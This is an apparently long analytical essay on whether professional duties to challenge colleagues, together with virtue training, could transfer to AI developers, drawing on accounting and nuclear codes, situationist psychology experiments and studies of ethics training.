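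A questioning attitude was a late addition to the list. A workshop in February 2010 agreed on the other eight traits, and NRC staff then decided that something about complacency was missing. An NRC leaflet describes complacency as a key contributor to the damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, and to an event at a Pennsylvania cancer treatment centre in which a patient died. A study by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also found strong support for the trait among plant workers.

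Several commenters on the draft policy asked how the NRC would enforce it. The NRC replied that it could not, because a policy statement is not binding. It also said that it "will not monitor or trend values", which are the operator's responsibility, but would monitor performance, and that it had not developed the traits for use in inspections. This division of work is sensible because an inspector can see whether a crew stopped a repair after an unexpected reading, but not how much the crew cares about safety.

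Inspections cover parts of the questioning attitude anyway. The NRC's *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019) gives inspectors labels for the main cause of a deficiency. One label, "Challenge the Unknown", covers stopping when conditions are uncertain and dealing with the risks before going on. Another, "Avoid Complacency", covers planning for mistakes even when success seems likely. The NRC looks for patterns in these labels so that operators can fix a problem before it becomes serious, but it judges a plant's safety culture only through a separate assessment.

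The NRC's closest label to willingness to challenge is "Challenge Assumptions", under which people "offer opposing views when they think something is not correct". Inspectors consider it only when they assess safety culture during supplemental inspections. A practical reason is that a repair that went ahead despite a strange reading leaves a trace, but an unspoken objection doesn't. As a result, the NRC routinely checks whether people stop when they are unsure about equipment, but not whether they contradict a confident colleague.

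The NRC is set to drop even the routine labels. Its *Staff Requirements* (2026) approves a plan to classify findings by broad area only. Failing to stop in uncertain conditions would then fall under "human performance", along with poor documentation and inadequate training. An NRC index with entries from July 2026 still lists the 2019 labels, so the change may not have reached the manual. In March 2026 the commission also adopted changes that help cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut with long-term evidence that plants perform better than they did in 2000. That may well be right, but complacency is also hardest to notice during a long run of good results.

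Another label, "Conservative Bias," is especially relevant to release decisions. It means that people must determine that an action is safe in order to proceed, rather than determine that it is unsafe in order to stop. An engineer who doubts a test therefore has to show only that the team has not yet shown that the model is safe enough, not that it is dangerous. Someone still has to decide what "safe enough" means, but under this rule the team does not proceed while that question is open.

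### Pilots and programmers

Airlines treat speaking up as a skill that crews practise. *Crew Resource Management Training*, a 2004 advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes crew members who state their concern and persist until there is a clear resolution. This usefully adds persistence to the other definitions. A co-pilot who mentions low fuel once, gets no reply and falls silent has not done what the circular describes. US rules require airline crews to complete approved training of this kind, and instructors can watch for the behaviour in simulators. The circular itself is advisory, so it sets no penalty for a co-pilot who stays silent on an ordinary flight.

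The two computing codes that Griffin and colleagues cite apply most directly to AI developers. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires computing professionals to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. Under the code, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if leaders do not act on a report, but people should assess the situation before reporting because careless reports can also do harm. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) commits members to promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public or the environment. It also calls on them to seek, accept and offer honest criticism of technical work, which takes both humility and willingness to challenge.

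As written, these duties go further than the accountants' code. The ACM's duty begins with signs of risk, before anyone has made a false statement, and it explicitly considers going outside the organisation. The heaviest penalty either association can impose is expulsion. But developers can work on AI without joining either association and can carry on after being expelled, so the threat of expulsion means little to most of the people the codes address.

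| Field | Behaviour that counts | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy | standing one's ground, or challenging others when circumstances warrant | the accountant, then professional bodies and regulators | a duty to address the consequences and consider reporting; possible discipline |
| Nuclear power | questioning conditions, and stopping when they are uncertain | the operator, and inspectors once they find a deficiency | a label on the finding, and closer attention if a pattern appears |
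| Airlines | repeating a concern until there is a clear resolution | instructors, during training | no set penalty for one silence; no flying without the training |
| Computing | reporting signs of risk | ACM or IEEE, if someone complains about a member | at most, loss of membership |

In both accountancy and nuclear power, duties are enforced less strictly the closer their wording comes to describing character. Accountants are firmly required not to be associated with a misleading report, while strength of character appears as explanatory material. Nuclear inspectors routinely record a failure to stop, but not a failure to disagree. Neither profession seems to have found a way to punish someone for lacking a virtue, and probably neither should want one, since outsiders can rarely see a person's motives.

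### Finance leaders who do not always speak up

The accountants' code has had several years to influence conduct, but a much-cited survey appears to show that it has failed. IESBA's briefing note *The Role of Chief Financial Officers (CFOs)* (2026) reports that 68% of finance leaders are not confident of always speaking up against a consensus they disagree with, and 70% are not confident about strongly challenging the executive team on an important issue. The figures come from a survey by the accounting firm EY of 1,000 finance leaders in 21 countries. All of them worked for organisations with revenues above $1 billion, according to CFO Brew's *CFOs, C-suite clash over spending priorities* (2023).

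The original wording in EY's *How can bold CFOs reframe their role to optimize performance?* (2023) was different. In that report, 32% of respondents said they "always" speak up when their opinion differs from the consensus, and 30% said they "always" strongly challenge executives when they disagree on a key issue. The board's 68% and 70% are the remainders, so they include people who usually, but not always, speak up or challenge. EY's account does not mention confidence.

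This makes the figures much less alarming. Under the code, accountants should challenge others when circumstances warrant it, so a finance chief who lets a trivial disagreement pass is still complying. Always objecting may be a sign of poor judgement. The second figure is more worrying because it concerns key issues, but even there a quiet question can work better than a strong challenge. The disagreements EY discusses are also mostly about strategy. Two-thirds of respondents reported tensions within their leadership team over balancing short-term and long-term priorities. A finance chief who gives way over next year's research budget might still refuse to sign false accounts.

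Other results suggest that finance leaders see open disagreement as a minor part of the job. When EY asked which attributes a finance chief most needs in order to influence executives, 34% chose trusted relationships with investors or the board. Willingness to disagree and debate openly tied for last of eight, at 22%. Juan Uro, who leads an EY centre for executives, advised new finance chiefs that they may have to spend their first year building relationships before they can fully challenge their colleagues. That is probably good advice about strategy, but it would be a poor reason to wait a year before questioning a misleading report.

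The survey also cannot show whether the code's definition changed anyone's behaviour, because many finance leaders are not bound by the code. The briefing note describes a smaller survey by IESBA in 2025, in which 62% of 135 respondents belonged to no professional accounting body. Of the 35% who belonged to one, 19% said that no code of ethics applied to them and another 19% were unsure, together about 18 of 47 people. IESBA accepts that the sample doesn't represent the global market, but the result still counts against the view that publishing a definition is enough.

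A better test would compare people who are bound by the wording with similar people who are not. The delay between ICAS and ICAEW would have allowed this comparison between 2022 and 2025 if anyone had measured how often members of each institute challenged their superiors. In June 2026, IESBA (2026) asked its project team to look for differences in how finance chiefs approach ethical issues depending on whether they are professional accountants. In September, IESBA decided against a special standard for finance chiefs and against extending the code to people outside the profession, according to its *Role of Chief Financial Officers (CFOs)*. It will instead write guidance and test on a small scale whether it strengthens ethical awareness and decisions, which would also have been useful for the "strength of character" wording in 2020.

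### From the accountant to the firm

IESBA is now adding a standard for firms to its standard for individuals. In a presentation on the project, IESBA (2026) explained that its code addresses individuals' behaviour, but experience has shown that a firm's culture and governance also shape, empower or constrain that behaviour. Accounting Today's *IESBA decides to update code of ethics for firm culture and governance* (2026) lists eight elements of the planned framework, including incentives, independent input, and "open discussion and challenge".

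Respondents had raised this in 2020, when some asked for stronger material on whistleblowing. The board then added a reference to policies that protect people who report wrongdoing. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, wanted the code to make clear that its requirements apply whatever the workplace culture, so that nobody could use a bad employer as an excuse. The board agreed with the principle but thought the text already implied it. Both points seem right, because a bad culture makes a challenge harder and may reduce the blame for staying silent, but does not make a false report acceptable.

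In June 2026 the board decided that the new standard would have a single high-level requirement with supporting guidance, to avoid prescriptive rules and limit compliance costs. It planned to publish a draft in December 2026 and approve the final text by the end of 2027 (IESBA, 2026). A firm could find it as hard to judge when it has enough "open discussion" as an accountant finds it to judge when circumstances warrant a challenge.

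### What AI developers would have to copy

An AI company could easily adopt the same wording, declaring that integrity includes the strength of character to challenge others and that every tester should have a questioning attitude. This might help, because an engineer who objects to a release could cite the policy, and colleagues might find it harder to treat the objection as disloyal. But the computing codes already contain suitable wording, and the developers whom Griffin and colleagues interviewed had not consulted those codes.

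Copying the disciplinary system would be much harder. Accountants belong to professional bodies outside their employers that can act against them. AI development would need something similar, perhaps through licensing, before breaching a duty to challenge could carry a real penalty. It would also need rules specific enough to apply. The accountants' rule on misleading reports would transfer well. Suppose an engineer knows that a safety report leaves out a test in which the model helped with a dangerous biological procedure. Under such a rule, the engineer would have to get the report corrected or withdraw from it. The code also requires accountants, where appropriate, to tell clients and employers about the limitations of their work and what these imply. If safety teams had the same requirement, an outsider could check one part of their humility.

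Discipline works less well when the disagreement is about values. Suppose the report is complete and everyone accepts its risk estimate, but the team disagrees about whether the risk is acceptable. A tribunal could not fairly punish an engineer for taking the wrong side, because reasonable and informed third parties would disagree too, but it could punish someone for hiding the disagreement from the decision-makers. The accountants' code encourages members who face a conflict between principles to document the issue, the discussions and the reasons for their decision. An AI profession could require this, so that whoever approves the release at least knows that the team disagreed.

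The complaint about "an impossible position" would be even more serious in AI, where a junior engineer may see only one small part of a system and have no power to delay it. A duty to challenge is fair only if someone else has a duty to answer. The nuclear labels include such a duty for operators, who are expected to forbid retaliation and run a process for raising concerns that is independent of line management.

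AI developers would therefore need both words that describe the trait and rules backed by discipline. Enforceable rules can cover false reports, hidden disagreements and retaliation. They cannot specify which odd result a tester should look at again, or when to repeat an objection that a manager has already dismissed. For those judgments, the profession would still depend on people who have the trait. If a company could adopt only one provision at first, the rule against being associated with a misleading report would be the best choice, because it gives an engineer of ordinary courage a reason to refuse that does not depend on winning the argument.

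## Whether such traits can be taught and hold under pressure

A profession that relies on strength of character needs people whose character holds under pressure from deadlines and superiors. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris doubt that most people have such character. Starting in the late 1990s, they used experiments in social psychology to attack virtue ethics in Aristotle's tradition, and their critique is the best-known version of situationism in philosophy. If they are right, a company that trains its engineers in courage can't assume that they already have some courage to strengthen.

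### The situationist argument

The argument is about what Doris calls global character traits, which are both stable and consistent. A stable trait shows reliably in the same kind of situation, and a consistent one shows across very different situations that call for it. An engineer with stable honesty reports every failed test at the weekly review. If the honesty is also consistent, the engineer reports failures to an angry customer, on the night before a launch, and when the fault is their own.

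The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If most people had virtues or vices as global traits, suitable experiments would find most people behaving in line with them.
2. Experiments do not find this.
3. So most people do not have virtues or vices of this kind.

Harman and Doris add that Aristotelian virtue ethics assumes such traits and therefore faces a serious problem. They accept that people have "local" traits, such as honesty in weekly reviews, and Doris allows that a few people may be fully virtuous. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on helping and harming strangers, which bear on compassion, and they expected research on other virtues to give similar results. They are struck by how small the details are that lead people to behave well or badly, since bad behaviour alone would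 not prove their point.

### Students in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) report one of the experiments that situationists cite. They gave students at Princeton Theological Seminary questionnaires about their religious outlook and later asked each to prepare a short talk. The topic was either suitable jobs for seminary graduates or the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past an injured man and a Samaritan stops to help. An assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record the talk, saying either that they were late, that the staff there were ready, or that they had a few minutes to spare. The researchers had arranged for a man to be slumped in a doorway along the route, and he coughed twice and groaned as the student passed.

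Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help, even if only by telling someone in the next building about the man. Among students with time to spare, 63% helped. The share fell to 45% in the middle group and to 10% among those who thought they were late. Religious outlook did not predict who helped.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from small groups. They represent 5 students out of 8, 10 out of 22 and 1 out of 10. The middle group was larger because of a mistake in the random assignment. One helper in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. Hurry probably reduced helping, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

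The evidence on the topic of the talk is weaker still. Of the students preparing to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, against 29% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and Darley and Batson wrote that thinking about the parable "did not increase helping behavior". *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a post on a discussion forum, correctly objects that a sample this small cannot show the absence of an effect. By a standard calculation, the data fit anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of more than 50. The post then concludes that the parable does make people more helpful, but the experiment does not establish this either. Nor does it prove that moral lessons are useless.

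The students' own accounts are more useful for thinking about virtue. Almost all of those in a hurry remembered the man and later agreed that he might have needed help, but many had not thought so as they passed him. According to Darley and Batson, they had not seen the scene as "an occasion for an ethical decision". Other students arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided to keep going because the experimenter was relying on them. Darley and Batson attribute this to conflict rather than callousness.

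An engineer working towards a launch could fail in two ways. They might read an odd test result without noticing that it matters, or they might notice and still put the team's schedule first. Courage could help only in the second case. In the first, the engineer needs to be better at noticing, which is part of practical wisdom, and perhaps needs more time.

### Orders to continue

The psychologist Stanley Milgram put people under much more direct pressure in the early 1960s. His volunteers, who believed they were in a study of learning, were told to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. In one version, at 270 volts he screamed and demanded to stop, and his pleas later became desperate, while the experimenter told the volunteer to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy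 entry reports that 80% went to at least 270 volts and 65% went to the maximum of 450. That 65% is 26 of the 40 people in the version, a figure The Psychologist also gives.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 volunteers in total, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock, so the 65% figure is not typical. Eight features of the set-up affected the rate, including how legitimate and how directive the experimenter was, how close the volunteer was to the victim, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, volunteers stopped almost at once.

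These findings only partly support the situationists. Obedience clearly depended on the situation, but the legitimacy of an authority and one's closeness to a victim are not trivial. A sensible person might give weight to both, though not enough to justify what these volunteers did.

It is also unclear what the volunteers believed. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions, in which most of the obedient volunteers said they did not think the man was being hurt. If that is true, they showed trust in the experimenter more than indifference to suffering. However, someone who has just given the maximum shock has a strong reason to say this, so the recordings cannot show how many believed it at the time.

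David Kaposi and David Sumeghy later re-coded tapes of 136 sessions from four versions of Milgram's experiment, checking whether volunteers followed the whole procedure and not only whether they gave the shocks (Robbins, *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*). Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that the apparently obedient volunteers broke the study's rules most of the time. Robbins does not think this overturns Milgram's findings, but it does suggest that these people were not calmly carrying out instructions. An engineer can similarly go along with a release they dislike and do the remaining checks badly, which may be worse than either refusing or cooperating.

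*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, accepts that the experiments show the influence of situations but argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure to produce high obedience and that the bleak lesson about human nature rests on selective reporting. This is a good reason to distrust sweeping conclusions from the 65% figure, but researchers have found high obedience again in milder versions. The Psychologist describes a partial replication in Poland, where 90% of volunteers went to the highest level the researchers allowed, which was far lower than Milgram's. FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a replication catalogue, lists a successful 2025 study in which neither the location nor the stated purpose made a significant difference.

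In Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication of Milgram's experiments, volunteers who first saw another person refuse obeyed as often as those who did not, as FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one colleague's refusal will lead others to object. But Haslam and colleagues found that group pressure to disobey mattered in Milgram's own data, so perhaps several objectors can influence others even if one cannot.

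### Studies that did not hold up

Hagendorff relies on this kind of research, but some of the experiments he cites are much weaker than Milgram's and the one on seminarians. In one, Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers to find. Of those who found it, 88% then helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, against 4% of the rest. Readers should probably have doubted from the start that a dime could make so large a difference. Other researchers had trouble replicating the result, although many studies of mood and helping have found a similar pattern.

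Another of Hagendorff's sources, by Williams and Bargh, reported that people who had touched something warm behaved more warmly towards others. *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"* (Lynott, Corker, Wortman and colleagues, 2014) repeated one of its experiments with 861 people and did not find the effect. Hagendorff's preprint also cites the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Critics have since raised serious concerns about how the organisers ran it, and some want it removed from textbooks because of them. Hagendorff dropped the citation when he revised the paper.

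He also cites research on bystanders, which is sounder but easy to misread. In a well-known laboratory study, people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. But Philpot and colleagues later analysed 219 street-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. Most victims therefore got help, even though on average fewer than four of about 16 bystanders stepped in.

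Without the doubtful studies, Hagendorff would still have evidence that pressure changes conduct, but he could no longer suggest that almost any trivial influence does too. This matters for training because a company can prepare staff for deadlines and overbearing managers, but not for every trivial influence, such as finding a coin or holding a cup of coffee.

### Need and supply

Hagendorff argues that developers need fortitude because experiments show how strongly situations influence behavior. Harman and Doris use the same kind of experiment to argue that few people have traits like fortitude. Both views could be right, since a trait can be badly needed and scarce, but the experiments cannot show that fortitude works.

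Fortitude cannot explain why 35% of Milgram's volunteers stopped before the end if the only evidence of their fortitude is that they stopped. A researcher would have to measure the trait beforehand and then see whether it predicted refusal. Burger did something similar with empathy and the desire for control, and found little or no effect. Neither of these is fortitude, so the question remains open, but the result is not encouraging.

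### Averages, mixtures and rarity

Personality psychologists have long replied that one occasion is a poor test of a trait. Darley and Batson watched each student once and measured only their religious outlook, not their compassion, so they could not have found out whether the students were usually kind.

A standard formula shows how much repetition helps. Suppose that people's behaviour on any two occasions correlates at r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between their averages over two separate sets of k occasions is then:

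R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.2, R is 0.2 for single occasions, 0.71 for averages of 10 occasions and 0.86 for averages of 25. A manager who watched engineers through 25 meetings could therefore tell fairly reliably who tended to raise concerns, which would support the idea that people have character traits.

It is less helpful for a release decision, which happens once. On the same assumption, an engineer's average over 25 meetings correlates at about 0.42 with what they do on one new occasion. Even a perfect record of their past would raise the correlation to no more than 0.45 (the square root of 0.2), which accounts for a fifth of the variation between people on that occasion. Character in this sense is real and matters a great deal over a career, but a company could not rely on it for a dangerous release.

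Another reply is that people have consistent traits, but not virtues or vices. Miller (2023) argues that the Aristotelian categories are too simple to fit psychologists' findings, and proposes "mixed character" instead. A person with a mixed trait has some morally good dispositions and some bad ones, and the situation affects which operate. For example, an engineer may care about users and also dread looking foolish. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that fear of embarrassment explains much of what happened in the classic experiments, and that people do not realise how strong it is. If so, warning engineers about this fear might help them recognise why they want to stay quiet, though it would not make them brave.

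Some philosophers draw on a related model by the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, who describe personality as a pattern of "if... then" links. At a summer camp, one child reacted aggressively when teased by a peer, while another did not. Each child had a recognisable pattern, even though their behaviour changed with the situation. This suggests training people for particular situations, such as a senior colleague dismissing a test result, instead of for courage in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry warns that the model does not show that most people's patterns are virtuous, and that it may mostly restate common sense in technical language.

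Another defence of the volunteers is that a different virtue outweighed their compassion. They may have valued cooperation or trust, as the hurried students valued keeping their word to the experimenter. This is plausible, and it makes the problem harder for a company, because loyalty to colleagues is a good trait in an engineer but may also stop them from speaking up on the day of a release.

Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that Plato and Aristotle always thought virtue was rare, so experiments in which most people fall short do not refute them. This reply protects the theory but weakens the proposal for AI developers, because a company cannot staff its safety teams with virtuous people if there are hardly any.

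It might not need many, if one objection is enough to stop a release. If each member of a team had a one in ten chance of objecting under real pressure, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would object would be 41% for a team of five (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% for a team of 20. But people do not decide independently. In the experiment with the crash next door, one passive stranger kept most people in their seats. Team members' decisions would be more independent if they wrote down their verdicts before any discussion.

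### Courses and codes

Hagendorff holds that people's ethical dispositions can change at any age. He recommends that individual staff learn about the virtues and about practical remedies for problems such as unfairness, come to see that their own choices make a difference, commit themselves publicly, and discuss cases with colleagues. He warns against relying on rewards and punishments, since people may treat a fine as a price and pay it, and against forcing courses on people, who may resist. His first recommendation seems to conflict with his own argument that knowing about ethics rarely changes behaviour.

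Evaluations of ethics courses give some reason to think they can improve knowledge and reasoning. In *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?*, Watts, Medeiros, Mulhearn and colleagues (2017) combined 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants, and concluded that courses had become more effective over time. But such evaluations usually test what people know or how they respond to written cases, soon after the course ends. Someone who does well on these tests may still fail to speak up in a meeting a year later.

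Giving people a code of ethics is a much lighter intervention. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested it with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer and, in each of 11 short cases, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers randomly gave about half of them the ACM's code and told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the cases, among either students or professionals.

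Hagendorff's claim that principles do not influence developers' decisions rests on a study by McNamara and colleagues, but the study supports a narrower claim. The researchers asked people what they would do, minutes after some of them had seen a code of ethics, and did not observe what they did at work. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the study tested only what the text of the code added. With groups of about 50 professionals, it could easily have missed a modest effect. In a case about the duty to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code chose one of the actions, against 59% of those without it, a difference that could be chance or a real benefit. Researchers in other fields have had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical choices when people had a code.

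One of the cases resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run more cleanly during official tests. Safety evaluations of AI models also depend on nobody cheating in this way. The researchers' counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the test-evading software, including 21 of the 49 who had been given the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen story would have written the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 students would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from well-known scandals than from principles. The idea is promising, but the researchers did not control which students knew the story, and those who follow such news may already have been more careful.

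### Practice in reasoning and speaking up

*Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman, Oakes and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 555 people in total, that tested practice over a longer period. In the first, people kept a diary for a month about the most significant event of each day, some writing about themselves in the first person and others in the third. The third-person group became better at what the researchers call wise reasoning about conflicts with other people, which includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other viewpoints. The second experiment lasted a week, added a group with no instruction about pronouns, and produced the same effect.

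This is some of the better evidence that adults can learn part of humility, since it comes from random assignment and a repeated result. The method also takes little time. After a review, an engineer could spend a few minutes writing about herself in the third person, explaining why she had brushed aside a colleague's doubts. But reasoning well about a quarrel with a friend is quite different from judging a safety test, and the experiments did not show that the effect lasts for years or holds when a manager is angry.

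A medical study tested more strictly whether training makes people more willing to challenge others. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe, Minehart and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned about 70 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for a challenge. The anaesthetists who had already attended the workshop did not speak up significantly more than the others in any of the three events.

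The simulation is closer to conduct under pressure than any questionnaire, so this failure deserves more weight than a course's success in raising test scores. The anaesthetists often said afterwards that they had held back because they were unsure about the problem or respected the other person's experience. Humility seems to have kept them quiet when they should have spoken. A course on speaking up may therefore need to teach people to raise a concern while saying they are unsure, since someone who waits to be certain will often wait too long. One workshop is very little practice, and the result does not rule out a benefit from repeated sessions like those airline crews attend.

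### Seven bank employees

Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe studied training among people who work with AI. Seven employees of a Dutch bank volunteered for a Socratic dialogue, a structured conversation about a moral question. They were four data scientists, two legal specialists and a compliance and ethics expert, and all had experience with the systems that search customers' transactions for fraud and terrorism. A professional facilitator from outside the research team led the session, which lasted about two and a half hours.

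The dialogue had five phases:

1. The group agreed on a question that facts and law could not settle: "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?"
2. Each person described an experience of the problem, and the group chose one and questioned the person who had lived through it, looking for the moment when the conflict was sharpest.
3. Everyone imagined being in that moment and said what they would feel, think and do.
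4. They moved from the case to general judgements, which the researchers condensed into short maxims.
5. They looked for the value underneath the disagreement and settled on the protection of human dignity.

The group chose the experience of a legal specialist who had once taken a call from a customer with a frozen account. The customer had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation, and the bank's system had flagged the payments. The procedure required the specialist to say that the freeze was related to terrorism and to transfer the call at once. The customer's explanation sounded plausible and the specialist felt very uneasy, but a manager confirmed the instruction. The specialist later learned that the customer had done nothing wrong.

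The others imagined taking the call. One data scientist would have sympathized with the customer but been comfortable with the investigation. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect the customer from it. The maxims also conflicted. One was that empathy is important in judging whether someone is a criminal, while another was that empathy should play a part only when the machine is uncertain. The facilitator stopped people from giving opinions while they were still establishing what had happened, which some found difficult. Waiting to give opinions is useful practice for a safety review, where people often start defending a conclusion before they understand the result.

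The study by Wilders and his colleagues cannot support their conclusion that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom and strengthened fortitude. They had no comparison group and did not assess the participants beforehand or follow them afterwards, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed. The participants also did not describe their reasoning in terms of named virtues. The researchers added justice, care, honesty and responsibility when they interpreted the minutes. For example, they treated a remark about explaining the system to customers as evidence of honesty, although a person can recommend openness without being honest.

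The claim about fortitude is the weakest. Disagreeing with colleagues takes some courage, but the participants were volunteers in a session designed to welcome disagreement, and they had little to lose. The researchers suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions so that people speak more freely. That makes sense if the aim is good conversation, but it removes the pressure that fortitude is supposed to withstand.

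The frozen account is also an odd case for practising judgement under uncertainty. The employee already suspected the procedure was wrong, asked a manager, and had no power to change it. This looks more like ethical distress than uncertainty. Better judgement might have helped whoever designed the procedure, but the employee needed someone who would act on the objection. According to one maxim, people accept orders on sensitive matters more readily when they have voiced an opinion and feel heard. The danger is that a company could hold such dialogues, leave its procedures unchanged and find its staff more willing to follow them.

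The study does show that people who build and use AI at a bank can spend an afternoon examining a moral problem in detail, and that this reveals disagreements which a rule about "human dignity" would conceal. The paper lists four limitations: the time required, the need for a skilled facilitator, resistance to being questioned, and differences in power. It does not list the lack of a comparison group or follow-up, which matter more for judging whether the method works. But it is right that most earlier writing on virtue in AI was conceptual, and a small study of real staff is a reasonable start.

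### From knowledge to conduct

Training can change what people know, how they reason, what they say about themselves and what they do under pressure. A change in one of these does not necessarily lead to a change in another, and the studies above measured different things.

| Study | Compared with | When measured | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | varied | usually soon after the course | mostly knowledge and reasoning | courses became more effective over time |
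| Grossmann and colleagues | first-person diary | after a month, or a week | reasoning about personal conflicts | improved |
| McNamara and colleagues | a general statement about ethics | same session | self-reported intentions | no significant difference |
| Wilders and Martínez de Rituerto de Troya | nothing | during the session | what participants said | richer discussion, in the researchers' view |
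| Raemer and colleagues | workshop after the simulation | during the same course | conduct under simulated pressure | no significant difference |

Self-reports are an especially poor guide to conduct because people tend to overestimate how well they will behave. Hagendorff cites research in which people sincerely predicted that they would act on their values, then didn't when the situation arose. A developer who leaves a course promising to challenge the next bad release probably means it, but may not follow through.

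A proper test would observe what AI developers do. A company could randomly assign teams to repeated practice or to ordinary meetings of the same length, then include a serious flaw in a simulated release review some months later. Staff would have agreed in advance to such exercises without knowing when they would happen. Observers who did not know which teams had trained would record who raised the flaw and whether they persisted after a manager dismissed it. If 30% of untrained people would speak up, and training raised this to 50%, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more because members of the same team would surely influence one another. None of the individual studies of codes, workshops or dialogues above was large enough to detect such a difference reliably, so their failures to find an effect are also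 only weak evidence that training is useless.

Such a test would work best for flaws with a clear answer. In a dispute about values, observers could score only how people handled it, for instance whether they looked for the strongest objection.

Companies can change the conditions in which their staff make decisions without waiting for such a trial. Darley and Batson changed people's conduct without teaching them anything, by telling some of them that they had a few minutes to spare. A release schedule that leaves time for late objections might improve the conduct of an engineer of ordinary character more than another afternoon of ethics training would.

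## What happens when AI developers raise concerns at work

Extra time before a release helps only if a late objection can still change something. For an objection to change anything, a developer has to notice a problem, work out what to do about it, tell someone, and reach a person with the authority and willingness to act. This process can fail at any step, and character explains only some of the failures.

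### Noticing the problem

Most of the 40 developers Griffin and colleagues interviewed in 2022 knew that AI raises ethical problems. When asked about ethical debates in the field, 22 named particular issues, usually biased data, and 10 gave a more detailed account. Five had only a vague idea, and three knew of no debates. But spotting an ethical problem in one's own code is harder than knowing that face recognition can be biased. The interviewees very often saw their choices as purely technical, and one said that "just getting anything to work" took up most of developers' attention.

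*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied responsible AI (RAI) work in one organisation through both interviews and observation, because people can't describe problems they never noticed. The organisation had well-structured procedures, but staff who were not already committed to responsible AI largely ignored its assessment templates. One team filled them in afterwards just to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist said without stopping to check that the project had none, which may have been true.

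Pressure makes ethical problems harder to notice. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI companies the idea of "ethical fading", in which people lose sight of moral considerations while they concentrate on something else. The hurried seminary students in Darley and Batson's experiment seem to have experienced something similar. One of Griffin's interviewees described a workplace where people asked only whether a product complied with the law, and if it did, "then it's a mad race".

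### Finding someone to ask

Twenty-seven developers had been unsure what was ethical, and Griffin and colleagues asked them where they had gone for help. The researchers asked the other developers to imagine being in that situation and say where they would go.

| Source of help | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues or team members | 15 |
| A manager, or escalation through management | 11 |
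| Nowhere | 9 |
| Friends or family | 5 |
| Internal or external experts | 4 |
| Mentors | 3 |
| Social media | 3 |
| The community the system affects | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

Most people gave more than one answer, and the figures combine what some developers did with what others thought they would do, so fewer than 11 may actually raise a concern with a manager.

Even developers who found help did not always get help with the ethical question. A robotics researcher worried that the work might put people in their community out of work, but was only offered advice on making the grant proposal sound good. The developer who faced changing guidance about data on race was better placed, because the company employed policy experts and allowed staff to challenge them. But this developer added that "if you are rushed, you will just follow whatever the policy guidance says". Expert advice can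 improve a developer's judgement, but a deadline makes it more likely that the advice will replace that judgement.

Sixteen of the developers had received ethics training at work, but it covered only research integrity or compliance with rules on privacy and data security. Eleven had received no ethics training anywhere. All 38 who answered the question thought developers should have ethics training, though they wanted it as part of their daily work rather than as another course.

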